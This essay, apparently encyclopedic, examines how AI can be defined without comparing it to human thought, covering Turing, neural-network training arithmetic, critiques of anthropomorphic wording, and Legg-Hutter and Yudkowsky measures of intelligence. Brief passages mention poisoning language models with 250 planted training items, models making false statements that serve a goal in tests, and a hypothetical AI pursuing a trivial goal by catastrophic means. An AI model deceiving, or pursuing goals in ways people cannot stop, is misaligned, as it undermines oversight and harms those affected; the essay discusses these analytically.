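# Defining AI without comparing it to human thought, and whether policy arguments need the comparison

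## Two ways to say what AI is

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a branch of computer science and, in everyday use, the programs it produces, such as those that translate text, match photographs of faces, play board games or answer typed questions. People define it in two main ways. Some define it by comparison with humans, so a program counts as AI if it does what takes intelligence in a person or works the way a human mind does. Others define it by the program's own operations, data, scale and connections to the outside world.

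The choice of definition matters because legislators have to write down what their AI laws cover. Some well-known arguments for such laws also start from the claim that machines are becoming as intelligent as people, or more so. If AI can be defined without mentioning human thought, these arguments might also work without the comparison, or they might still need it.

### The name and the conjecture

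The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. In it, John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth. The Rockefeller Archive Center knows of no earlier use of the term. The linguist Emily Bender, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), regards it as a marketing term from that first use onward.

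In their 1955 Dartmouth proposal, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon conjectured that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They hoped to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

The proposal contains both ways of defining AI. Its working definition, quoted in *A.I. go by many names* (Dahlke, 2024), compares machines with humans: the problem is to make a machine "behave in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so ...". But one of its seven research topics, "Theory of the Size of a Calculation", can be studied without asking how people think. It starts with a problem whose answers a machine can check. Trying every possible answer in order would solve it, but too slowly,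 so the proposers wanted a way to measure how efficient a calculation is.

### Turing's substitute question

Five years earlier, the British mathematician Alan Turing had tried to avoid such definitions. Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and dropped it within a paragraph. If the answer depended on how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he thought absurd.

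Turing replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

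An experiment can answer the new question, but the question still uses a human being as the standard of comparison. One of Turing's sample exchanges shows how much that matters. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105621, which is too low by a hundred. Whether or not Turing intended the error, an interrogator would soon recognize a machine that always replied instantly and correctly.

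Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the imitation game well. Success therefore counts in a machine's favour, but failure proves little. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) calls the test one-sided for this reason, since a machine could be intelligent and still know too little about people to imitate one.

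### What the machine does

Turing's paper also contains an account of computing that doesn't depend on comparison with humans, although it starts with a person doing calculations. Müller notes in *Philosophy of AI* that before about 1945, a "computer" was a person whose job was to work through long calculations by fixed steps. Turing introduced the digital computer as a machine that can carry out any operation such a person could. He noticed that this would be circular as a definition, so he went on to describe the machine's parts: a store for numbers and instructions, a unit that performs single operations, and a control that keeps the instructions in the right order.

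One of his examples is the instruction 6809430217. The final 17 stands for a kind of addition, and the other digits give the storage positions of the two numbers to be added. The machine puts the result back in the second position. Another kind of instruction sends the machine to a different point in the list of instructions if a certain position holds a zero, so a short list can repeat until some condition is met. By this stage, the explanation no longer refers to the human clerk.

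A computational procedure is a specified sequence of operations that turns inputs into outputs. An algorithm is a step-by-step method for reaching a result, and a program is an algorithm in a form that a machine can run.

Most of today's prominent AI systems use neural networks, which are named after nerve cells but work by arithmetic. A simple unit in a network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. With inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 4, the unit computes 1 − 3 + 4 and passes on 2. The weights and the constant are the unit's parameters. Large networks have billions of parameters. Their units are arranged in layers, and the output of one layer becomes the input of the next.

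A program sets these parameters automatically, in a process called training. It starts with random values, runs the network on some examples and measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the error, moves each one a little in the better direction, and repeats the cycle on more examples. Inference is the use of the trained network to produce outputs from new inputs, without changing the parameters.

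Engineers measure the amount of work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The example above took four, not counting the check for a negative total. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training. As a rule of thumb, many language models need about six operations per parameter for each fragment of training text, two to run the network and four to work out the corrections. A network with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of text would need roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

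Turing wanted to allow for a machine that works even though its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they used largely experimental methods. Trained networks come close to this. Engineers can list every operation, but they often cannot say what a particular parameter contributes to a particular answer. A procedural description covers a system's operations, data, scale and connections to the world without referring to human thought. Such a description can therefore include all of the system's arithmetic and still explain rather little.

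### One system, described twice

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and calculates how probable each possible next fragment is. A surrounding program picks a fragment, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. Developers can connect this loop to other software. For example, a woman in Leeds might ask such a system to find the cheapest train to London on Friday morning and add it to her calendar.

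In terms of operations, the surrounding program first joins her request to a text that lists the available tools and the format for calling each one. The network then outputs, fragment by fragment, a line in that format containing the name of a timetable search, a route and a date. The program recognises the format, sends the query to a rail server and adds the reply, a list of trains and fares, to the text. The network runs again and outputs a calendar entry for the 7.15, which the program passes to the calendar service. The network runs a third time, its parameters unchanged throughout, and outputs a sentence with the time and the fare, which the program displays.

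Here is the same morning in words used for human thought: the assistant understood what she wanted, decided to check the timetable, weighed up the fares, chose the 7.15 and remembered to put it in her calendar.

The second version is shorter, and it may well be more useful to the woman, since she can learn from it what to expect if she asks for a cheaper train next week. It also uses anthropomorphic language, wording that attributes human capacities to a machine, and we can't tell from the events whether "understood" is literally true. It leaves out facts a security officer would want, namely that the program had permission to write to her calendar and would have passed on a wrong entry in the same way.

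The first version also has gaps. It doesn't explain why the output was the 7.15 rather than another train, and the operations alone don't determine what the symbols stand for. In Müller's example, a row of switches in the state 1010110 can represent the number 86, the letter V or a shade of grey, depending on convention. Calling a string of digits a departure time likewise depends on how people use it. This connects the symbols to the world without claiming that the machine thinks as people do.

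### Where a procedural definition belongs

The best-known map of definitions of AI comes from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It sorts them by two questions: is AI about thinking or about acting, and is the standard human beings or ideal rationality? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the result as a table of four goals:

| | Human standard | Ideal standard |
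|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Systems that think like humans | Systems that think rationally |
| Acting | Systems that act like humans | Systems that act rationally |

The philosopher John Haugeland belongs at the top left, because he wrote of machines with minds "in the full and literal sense". Turing's game is the main example at the bottom left. The computer scientist Patrick Winston and others whose goal is sound reasoning, whether by humans or by anything else, belong at the top right. Russell and Norvig place their own view at the bottom right. Russell defines an agent as a function from what it observes to what it does, and a perfectly rational agent as the function with the highest expected score on some measure of performance. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, is similar.

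The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that all four answers in the table define AI by what the field is trying to build. A procedural definition does not fit in the table because it defines AI by the methods used. Like the answers in the right-hand column, it does not use a human standard, but it applies to a system whether or not that system does anything well. It is closest to what Müller calls "technical AI", a set of computer-science methods that includes search, logic programming and machine learning. He contrasts this with "classical AI", the programme of building intelligent computer-based agents.

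Defining AI by procedure requires saying which procedures count. McCarthy answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that does not relate it to human intelligence, because we cannot yet say in general which computational procedures we want to call intelligent. Dahlke uses linear regression, which fits a line to data, to show how the boundary blurs. It takes in data, optimises a goal and improves as more data arrive, so it can formally count as AI if the goal is modest enough. Someone who defines AI by procedure can respond with a list of methods, which will need regular revision, or can name the particular systems at issue and avoid the general term. McCarthy's difficulty is serious for anyone who needs the word "intelligent" to divide programs into two groups, but it does not prevent anyone from describing a given program.

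### Three comparisons and three parts of an argument

Calling a machine "human-like" or "smarter than us" can mean several things, which need separate names. The categories below are meant only for clarity and are not standard in the literature.

- A comparison of process is a claim that a machine does, or does not, work inside as a human mind does. Example: "The model only predicts words; it doesn't understand them."
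- A comparison of performance is a claim about how a machine's results on a task stand against human results. Example: in March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in four games out of five.
- A comparison of power is a claim about whether people could stop, reverse or resist what a system brings about. Example: "By the time the operators noticed, the program had spread to more machines than they could clean."

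The first example is a denial, but it still compares AI to human thought. People who insist that machines do not think rely just as much on an idea of what human thought is as people who insist that they do.

A program's performance, the process behind it and how easily people can stop it can vary independently. McCarthy observed in 2007 that chess programs play at grandmaster level with a narrower set of mechanisms than a human player has, and make up for it with enormous amounts of computation. They match or beat people in performance but differ in process, and anyone can stop them by closing the window. A computer worm would fail any exam, yet it may be very hard to stop. Turing's game tests performance, though the question it replaced, whether machines can think, seems to be about process.

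One part of a policy argument may depend on a claim that another part doesn't need. For example, a hypothetical rule might require developers of language models to pay for an outside safety test.

- The scope is what the rule covers. Example: "all language models on sale to the public".
- The risk premise is why those things are dangerous. Example: "such models could help an untrained person to make a poison".
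- The trigger is what sets off a duty. Example: "the developer must pay for a test once training compute passes a set figure".

The scope and the trigger here involve no comparison with people. The risk premise mentions a person, but as someone who receives help, and it is unclear whether this compares the model with anyone. If a legislator kept the scope and the trigger but changed the premise to "such models will soon out-think us", the text of the rule could stay the same, but the case for it would depend on a claim about human intelligence. For any argument for regulating AI, we should therefore ask which parts need a comparison, and which comparison they need.

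## The case for describing procedures and dropping the comparison

Some critics want people to describe computer systems by what the systems do, without using words for human thought, and a few would give up the term "AI" altogether. They give four reasons, any of which could be good even if the others were bad. The term covers systems that have little to do with each other. People who use words like "understand" assume something that researchers still have to show. Such words also draw attention away from the people who build and use a system, and they limit what researchers think of trying.

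### One name for many systems

Bender argues in her encyclopedia article that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People use the term for programs that calculate the likely shape of a protein, find good chess moves, turn speech into text or match photographs of the same person. They also use it for programs that supposedly tell from a photograph of a face whether someone is a criminal. Bender says these are separate systems and that engineers built each one for its own purpose, even where some use similar parts. A single program that did all this would seem able to learn almost anything, but one program's success with proteins is no evidence that another can spot criminals.

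Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, make the same case with military examples. The US Department of Defense searches its own policies with GAMECHANGER, a program that uses a language model mainly to find documents. The German armed forces use iFinder, which searches documents and also generates text. Its vendor claims it can't make things up because it works from the organisation's own checked data. Wood and colleagues reject this because a language model still outputs probable next words, which may not match the documents. Invented statements are therefore a serious worry with iFinder and a much smaller one with GAMECHANGER. Clearview AI's face-matching software, which the company offered to Ukraine, raises the separate questions of whether Clearview could lawfully collect billions of photographs from the internet and how reliable the matches are.

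Wood and colleagues conclude that nobody should discuss, criticise or regulate "AI" as such. They want speakers to avoid the word as far as possible and name the kind of system they mean, such as a language model or a computer-vision system.

Some findings do apply to more than one system. Wood and colleagues cite research in which an attacker could compromise a system by planting 250 poisoned items in its training data. They think this puts virtually all language models at risk, because nearly all of them rely on data from the public internet. A finding applies to other systems if they share the feature behind it, and we can't tell from the name "AI" which features they share. Bender's description of the systems as purpose-built also fits some of them badly. Customers can use a single large language model to translate letters, summarise reports and write code.

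All this concerns scope, or what a rule covers. Someone could accept it, write only about language models, and still claim that these models reason as people do. Bender links scope to the comparison with humans by arguing that definitions of AI which don't name particular technologies tend to rely on a vague likeness to people. Such definitions leave it unclear whether a program counts if it does something that only people could do before, or only if it can do anything a person can.

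### Words that assume the answer

Programmers name the parts of a program to remember what each part is for, but the names don't affect how the program runs. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a part will do. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes his main example, a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott says this researcher is begging the question "until proven innocent", and may mislead many people, above all himself. He says the researcher should call the loop "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott making the same complaint about "GOAL".

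We can try this on ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot. As Bender describes it, one rule swapped "you" and "I" and added a stock phrase, so that "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" Another could respond to the word "everybody" with "Who in particular are you thinking of?" If Weizenbaum had called these rules UNDERSTAND, the name would have been the only evidence of understanding. A large language model is a harder case, because its arithmetic doesn't obviously settle whether it understands. McDermott puts the burden of proof on whoever uses the word, but doesn't claim that nobody could meet it.

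Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1985 complaint that anthropomorphism in computing was "so pervasive that many of my colleagues don't realize how pernicious it is". Dijkstra is also known for saying that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. English speakers don't usually say that submarines swim, and if they started to, a naval engineer who already knew a submarine's speed, depth and noise would learn nothing more about it.

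People draw conclusions from the word "understand" that they don't draw from "swim". If a doctor understands a disease, we expect her to cope with an unusual case. Someone who hears that a program understands the disease may expect the same of the program, even if it has only done well on common cases. Technical terms can cause similar trouble. *Strategic polysemy in AI discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that words such as "hallucination" and "agent" combine a narrow technical definition with broader human associations. A speaker can then impress an audience with the everyday meaning and, if someone objects, defend only the technical one.

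Shanahan (2022) gave a similar warning about the words "knows", "believes" and "thinks" in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He argued that as language models get better at mimicking human language, people more easily see them as more human-like than they are. He recommended that we keep reminding ourselves how the systems work.

Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a language model is only a next-word predictor. He rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) and says he prefers to ask how we should use words. He also separates two meanings of "language model". Strictly, the term means only the function that calculates probabilities for the next fragment, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. People also use the term for the larger system, such as a chatbot. If a chatbot can look up a timetable, "it knows the train times"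 may be useful to say of the chatbot but false of the function.

Other critics are less careful and make the comparison themselves. Bender and Inie write that AI systems don't make mistakes or answer questions, and that they differ fundamentally from human cognition. *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* describes face recognition as comparing pixels with a reference set and returning the most probable match, and adds that the system doesn't recognise anything "in any human way". These denials still compare how machines work with how people think, and the description of face recognition would be just as informative without the denial. The case for describing procedures is therefore stronger if its supporters leave open whether machines think.

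### The people responsible

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" to show how grammar can encourage readers to see someone acting on purpose. The verb "says" gives ChatGPT the role of a speaker. This effect could matter when something goes wrong. As Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* points out, responsibility seems less clear if a system "decided" than if a company configured, tested and deployed a model whose limits it knew.

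Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI discourse*, call this failure to notice the people "sociotechnical blindness". They suggest using "AI system" to mean a program together with the people who design, start, monitor and maintain it, and the institutions they work in.

One of their examples is a program that buys shares in the company that scores best on some measure. Its designers have to decide what it does in a tie. The program could ask its user, take the first company in alphabetical order, or use a random number. If it never asks, people may call it autonomous, and they may be unable to predict what it will buy. But a designer wrote the rule for ties, and an investor switched the program on. The word "autonomous" suggests free will, but here it means only that nobody steps in while the program runs.

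Johnson and Verdicchio argue that fears of uncontrollable machines are misdirected, because designers set the range of what a program can do. For example, a Microsoft chatbot learned racial slurs from Twitter users, but it did not learn to use internet banking. This argument is weaker for a language model that can write and run its own code on a computer with an internet connection, because the range its designers set includes many actions they never considered. Johnson and Verdicchio's point about responsibility still holds, since someone chose to connect the model to those tools and release it.

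### A policy sentence rewritten

In March 2022 the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law stopped using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Tucker (2022), in *Artifice and Intelligence*, explained the decision as the centre's director and gave four rules for replacing them:

- Be as specific as possible about what the technology is and how it works. Instead of "face recognition uses artificial intelligence", the centre might write that companies use massive data sets to train algorithms to match images of faces.
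- Say so when corporate or government secrecy prevents you from understanding a technology.
- Name the companies that make and spread it.
- Attribute agency to the people who build and use the technology, never to the technology itself. "Machine training", for example, sounds like something that a person does with a machine.

Consider an invented rule for a benefits office:

> If an AI system decides that a claim is suspicious, the claimant must get an explanation.

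Here is the same rule in Tucker's style, with an invented company:

> The benefits office pays Exemplar Ltd for software that compares each new claim with 200,000 old ones. The more a claim resembles those that officials judged fraudulent, the higher its score. The office stops payment if the score is above 80. We do not know how the software weighs each detail, because Exemplar treats this as a trade secret. When the office stops payment because of a score, it must give the claimant an explanation.

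The longer version is much more useful to a claimant's lawyer. It shows that the office could change the limit of 80, and that the scores depend on what officials thought of earlier claims. If those officials suspected one group of people too readily, the scores may repeat that bias. It also makes clear that the office has to provide the explanation.

But the new version is more than four times as long and covers less, because the rule would no longer apply if the office replaced the scores with a language model that reads claimants' letters. The word "decides" also suggested that no official looks at the claim before the money stops, and the rewrite has lost this. Writing that the office "decided that her claim was suspicious" wouldn't help either, since nobody there had read the claim. Officials chose a limit, and the software's output then determined which claims were above it.

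A third version avoids these problems:

> If the benefits office stops a payment because of a computer's output, and no official has reviewed the claim, the office must give the claimant an explanation.

This is short, doesn't attribute thought to the computer and covers both kinds of software, but it doesn't describe how the software works. A definition can therefore drop mental words without describing procedures. A legislator writing a rule may only want the mental words removed, while an inspector who has to check the software also needs a description of its procedures.

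Replacement words can also express opinions. Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, plans to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools" to stress that companies sell them for profit. Even Tucker's word "training" comes from what people do with pupils and animals.

### What researchers may overlook

Ibrahim and Cheng measured how common human-like wording is in computer science. Their method takes a sentence about a system, network or model, blanks out the word "system", "network" or "model", and uses a small language model to calculate the probability of "he", "she" and "it" in the gap. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "he" or "she" to the probability of "it". If these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. A sentence counts as anthropomorphic if its score is above zero.

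They applied this to the abstracts of 158,847 papers from 2023 and 2024. The share with at least one such sentence rose from 34 to 40 per cent over the two years, and from just over 40 to 48 per cent among papers about large language models. However, one sentence is a lenient threshold, and the score measures how a sentence reads, which may not be what its author believes.

Ibrahim and Cheng are mainly concerned with the assumptions behind the wording, and reasoning is one of their examples. Researchers found that language models solve more problems when a prompt tells them to think step by step and they write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, much as a person might work aloud. Another team fed the network's internal numbers straight back in as the next input, without turning them into words. Ibrahim and Cheng take this as a sign that reasoning tasks may not need human language.

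Deception is another example. If a model's false statement serves some goal in a test, researchers may ask whether the model intended to deceive. Ibrahim and Cheng suggest treating the output as a kind of role-play. Researchers would then look at which texts the developers used for training and how later adjustments changed the outputs. Developers can alter the training texts and the adjustments whether or not the model has intentions.

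Some of their other examples are less convincing. They say that developers split text into words and parts of words because this feels natural to people, and that splitting it into bytes, the small units in which computers store text, may work better. But common methods choose the fragments by counting which characters often occur together. The choice between fragments and bytes may have more to do with how much computation each requires than with how people read.

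Ibrahim and Cheng don't want researchers to abandon the comparison. They credit it with helping to produce useful methods, including step-by-step prompting, and they ask for "both-and" instead of "either-or". Their evidence supports trying more approaches, but not dropping the human ones.

### Comparing models with markets and print

Some writers compare AI with something other than human minds. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses a huge amount of information about what people want and what things cost to make, so a buyer can use it without knowing the details. Similarly, a large model summarises an enormous body of text and images and lets people rearrange it. On this view, someone who uses a chatbot to write a cover letter is dealing indirectly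 with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's outputs.

This is still a comparison, but with technologies such as print and banking rather than with human thought. It is practical because societies have long experience with these technologies. Print led to libel laws and editors, and banking led to deposit insurance. The comparison also raises questions that people may miss if they ask only how clever a model is. One is who profits when a company summarises other people's work. Another is whether writing will become more uniform, since models are most accurate on the kinds of text that are most common in their training data.

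Farrell and colleagues also argue that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents. People and other animals perceive a changing world, revise their ideas about it and form new goals, while large models, in their view, have no conception of truth and falsity. The analogy with print doesn't depend on this comparison of process, because someone who thinks that language models do understand could still worry about who profits from them.

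Markets and print are also poor analogies for some uses of these models, because neither can take actions such as sending an email. Wood and colleagues describe Ask Sage, a platform for US government employees that combines language models with software that carries out tasks on its own. Farrell and colleagues accept that more agent-like systems may come and would need a separate debate. For a program that takes actions, a description of its permissions would be more useful than either analogy.

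### Does the wording mislead readers?

Many of these critics also claim that human-like wording changes what people believe about AI, which experiments can test. Earlier results were mixed. In 2022 Markus Langer and colleagues tested whether the name for an automated system affects how people see it. Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "machine learning" or "decision support systems". But when Inie, Bender and two colleagues tested human-like descriptions in 2024, they found no overall effect on trust.

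Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they recruited people in the United States through an online survey platform. They kept 815 of 900 responses, excluding people who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles.

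Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products. For each technology, one group read a version with human-like wording and another read a version without it. One text said that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read about catastrophic dangers from AI, so the researchers could check whether a single reading session can change opinions at all.

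The researchers looked at thirteen measures, including who is to blame for harm, whether people could lose control of AI, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society. They reported the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 against an effect means that the data are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as they are if it does.

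| Comparison | Evidence of an effect | Evidence against an effect | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like or plain wording, both technologies | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Human-like or plain wording, language models only | 1 (weak) | 7 | 5 |
| Human-like or plain wording, recommendation systems only | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Before and after the text on dangers | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The text on dangers made people view AI's effect on society less positively (Bayes factor 147,324 in favour of a change) and reduced their confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its wording.

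The experiment also directly tests whether naming companies helps readers hold them responsible. One text described recommendation systems as "strongly influencing" what people buy, while the other described companies as using the systems to do this, which is close to what Tucker recommends. But for recommendation systems, the evidence was against any effect on how much people blamed developers or the AI system itself.

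However, the text on dangers didn't clearly change how people assigned blame either, so opinions about blame may be hard to move in one session. For language models, the results were inconclusive on losing control and on blaming the AI system, two of the beliefs that critics of human-like wording care about most. The change in confidence in safety testing is also less certain than its Bayes factor suggests, because participants answered different questions on that topic before and after reading, and no group read an unrelated text for comparison. The main comparison between wordings doesn't have this problem, because all the groups answered the same questions.

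Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. Those who read about dangers described it in somewhat more human-like terms afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, and elsewhere they call a factor of 2.89 weak.

They point out that effects could be too small for their sample to detect, or could build up over years of reading. Their participants were English speakers in the United States and probably not typical of the population. The plain texts also kept some vocabulary that critics dislike, including "deep learning" and "AI boom", so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if writers dropped the name "AI". It also doesn't test McDermott's worry that researchers mislead themselves. His logical point doesn't depend on readers' opinions, since calling a program "UNDERSTAND" is no evidence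 that it understands, even if the name fools nobody.

### Keeping the label

The programmer Simon Willison defended the term "AI" in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024). He agreed that language models are not intelligent in the way people are. But he argued that academics had used the name since the 1950s, and that most people didn't know what a "large language model" was. He thought people needed an agreed term to discuss the technology, and that "AI" was good enough.

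Two days later, in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Willison apologised for the tone of the post. He accepted that there were many good arguments against the term and said he had been uncomfortable with it himself. He still preferred to spend his time explaining how the systems work, but he now called this a personal decision and regretted implying that others should do the same.

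His defence is reasonable for a headline or the name of a university department. "Atom" comes from a Greek word meaning "uncuttable", and physicists kept the word after they had split one. A name can outlast the theory behind it, so someone who says "AI" needn't believe that machines have minds. This doesn't answer Wood and colleagues' complaint that the term is too broad. A defender can meet that complaint by using "AI" for the field and naming the particular system whenever a claim depends on which system is meant.

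Using the word as evidence of what a product can do is harder to defend. Willison himself warned of harm when people deploy these systems believing they are trustworthy and intelligent. He suggested telling people that today's systems are "not AGI", and defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. That suggestion brings back the comparison with humans, and it gives a buyer less information than a list of tasks the product fails at.

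## Defining intelligence as success at goals

Some researchers also want a definition that doesn't refer to people, but they keep the word "intelligence". They define it by results, so a system is more intelligent if it reaches more goals in more situations, however it works inside. This puts a fly, a dog, a person and a chatbot on one scale, and a machine could score above people without resembling them.

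### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned this idea into a formula. They couldn't use IQ, because an IQ score compares a person with other people. On early tests, a ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests score each person relative to a larger group. Machines have no stable comparison group, since some may perform many orders of magnitude better than others and new ones keep appearing.

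Legg and Hutter collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and based their own on what those had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that receives information and picks actions. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a number called the reward, and the agent responds with an action. The reward replaces an explanation of the goal, much as a trainer teaches a dog to roll over by giving it a treat when it does.

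The formula adds up an agent's results over all environments:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent's policy, the rule that picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is a single environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment, averaged over any chance events.
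- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short program can print it. A long random string usually has a high one.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it, so simple environments count for more.
- Σ means "add up the results", and Υ is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

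In two invented games, an agent answers "up" or "down" in each of four rounds. The steady game gives a reward of 1/4 for every "up". The switching game gives 1/4 whenever an answer differs from the one before, so the first answer earns nothing. Suppose the shortest program for the steady game is 3 bits long and the shortest for the switching game is 5 (real ones would be much longer). One policy always answers "up", and another alternates, starting with "up".

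| | Weight | Reward for "always up" | Reward for "alternate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady game | 1/8 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Switching game | 1/32 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Weighted total | | 0.125 | 0.086 |

"Always up" scores higher because it plays the simpler game perfectly. Neither policy learns, but a third policy could answer "up" first, then keep answering "up" if that earned a reward and alternate if it didn't. It would earn 1 in the steady game and 3/4 in the switching game, for a total of 0.148.

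The real sum covers infinitely many environments, so adapting matters far more than it does here. Legg and Hutter give the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which earned a very high reward at chess but could do nothing else. Chess has only a small weight in the sum, so a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would score higher.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests rely on it too. If a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4 and then gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions over a wide range of environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor to justify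 the weights.

### Optimization measured in bits

In *Optimization*, a blog post now on the discussion site LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) starts from how unlikely good outcomes are to happen by luck. A car contains very roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no other arrangement of them would drive. Whoever builds one has hit a tiny target in a huge space of possibilities. Yudkowsky calls anything that does this an optimization process, including natural selection, which has no mind.

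To measure the power of the process, we rank all possible outcomes by its preferences and count those at least as good as the one it achieved. Suppose a school can arrange its exams in 1,024 ways and ranks them by how few pupils have two exams at once. A program that finds the best timetable hits a target of 1 in 1,024. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, this counts as 10 bits of optimization. If it finds only the fourth best, four timetables are at least as good, so the target is 1 in 256 and the program gets 8 bits. Hitting a target of one in a million takes about 20 bits.

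This calculation doesn't refer to human ability, and in a second post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that it shouldn't. In his view, people tend to ignore solutions that seem obvious to them, even ones a chimpanzee could never find, so they see no progress in AI until a machine does something that would take a person some effort. He thought that how impressive a solution looks to humans was too complicated to serve as the basic measure.

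Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, so he didn't equate it with these bits. Evolution produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but it used millions of species and an enormous amount of time, so he calls it stupid by human standards.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing about the risks of advanced AI, suggested calling Legg and Hutter's definition the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. The definition is close to Yudkowsky's idea, but Legg and Hutter add up a policy's expected results over all environments, while Yudkowsky's bits measure how good one outcome is compared with the alternatives.

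Legg himself objected to measuring optimisation in bits in a comment on Yudkowsky's first post. He argued that the size of a target is a poor guide to how clever the search was. A tiny target in a gigantic space is easy to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, like the top of a single hill, while a larger target can be almost impossible to find if the space is full of false summits. Another commenter noted that without counting time or resources, the best method is usually to try every possibility. In a later discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, a participant replied that the measure already includes them implicitly.

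Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* added two cases. In the first, a village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He then has more optimization power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. In the second, an AI's only goal is that a certain coin won't land heads on its next toss. Half of the outcomes already satisfy that goal, so the AI can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a vast structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin is gone.

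The second case matters more for policy. The bits measure how well a process meets its own goal and leave out its other effects on the world. A system that pursued a modest goal by catastrophic means would get a low score. The bits therefore can't replace a comparison of power, which is about whether people could stop or reverse what a system brings about.

### What "optimization process" assumes

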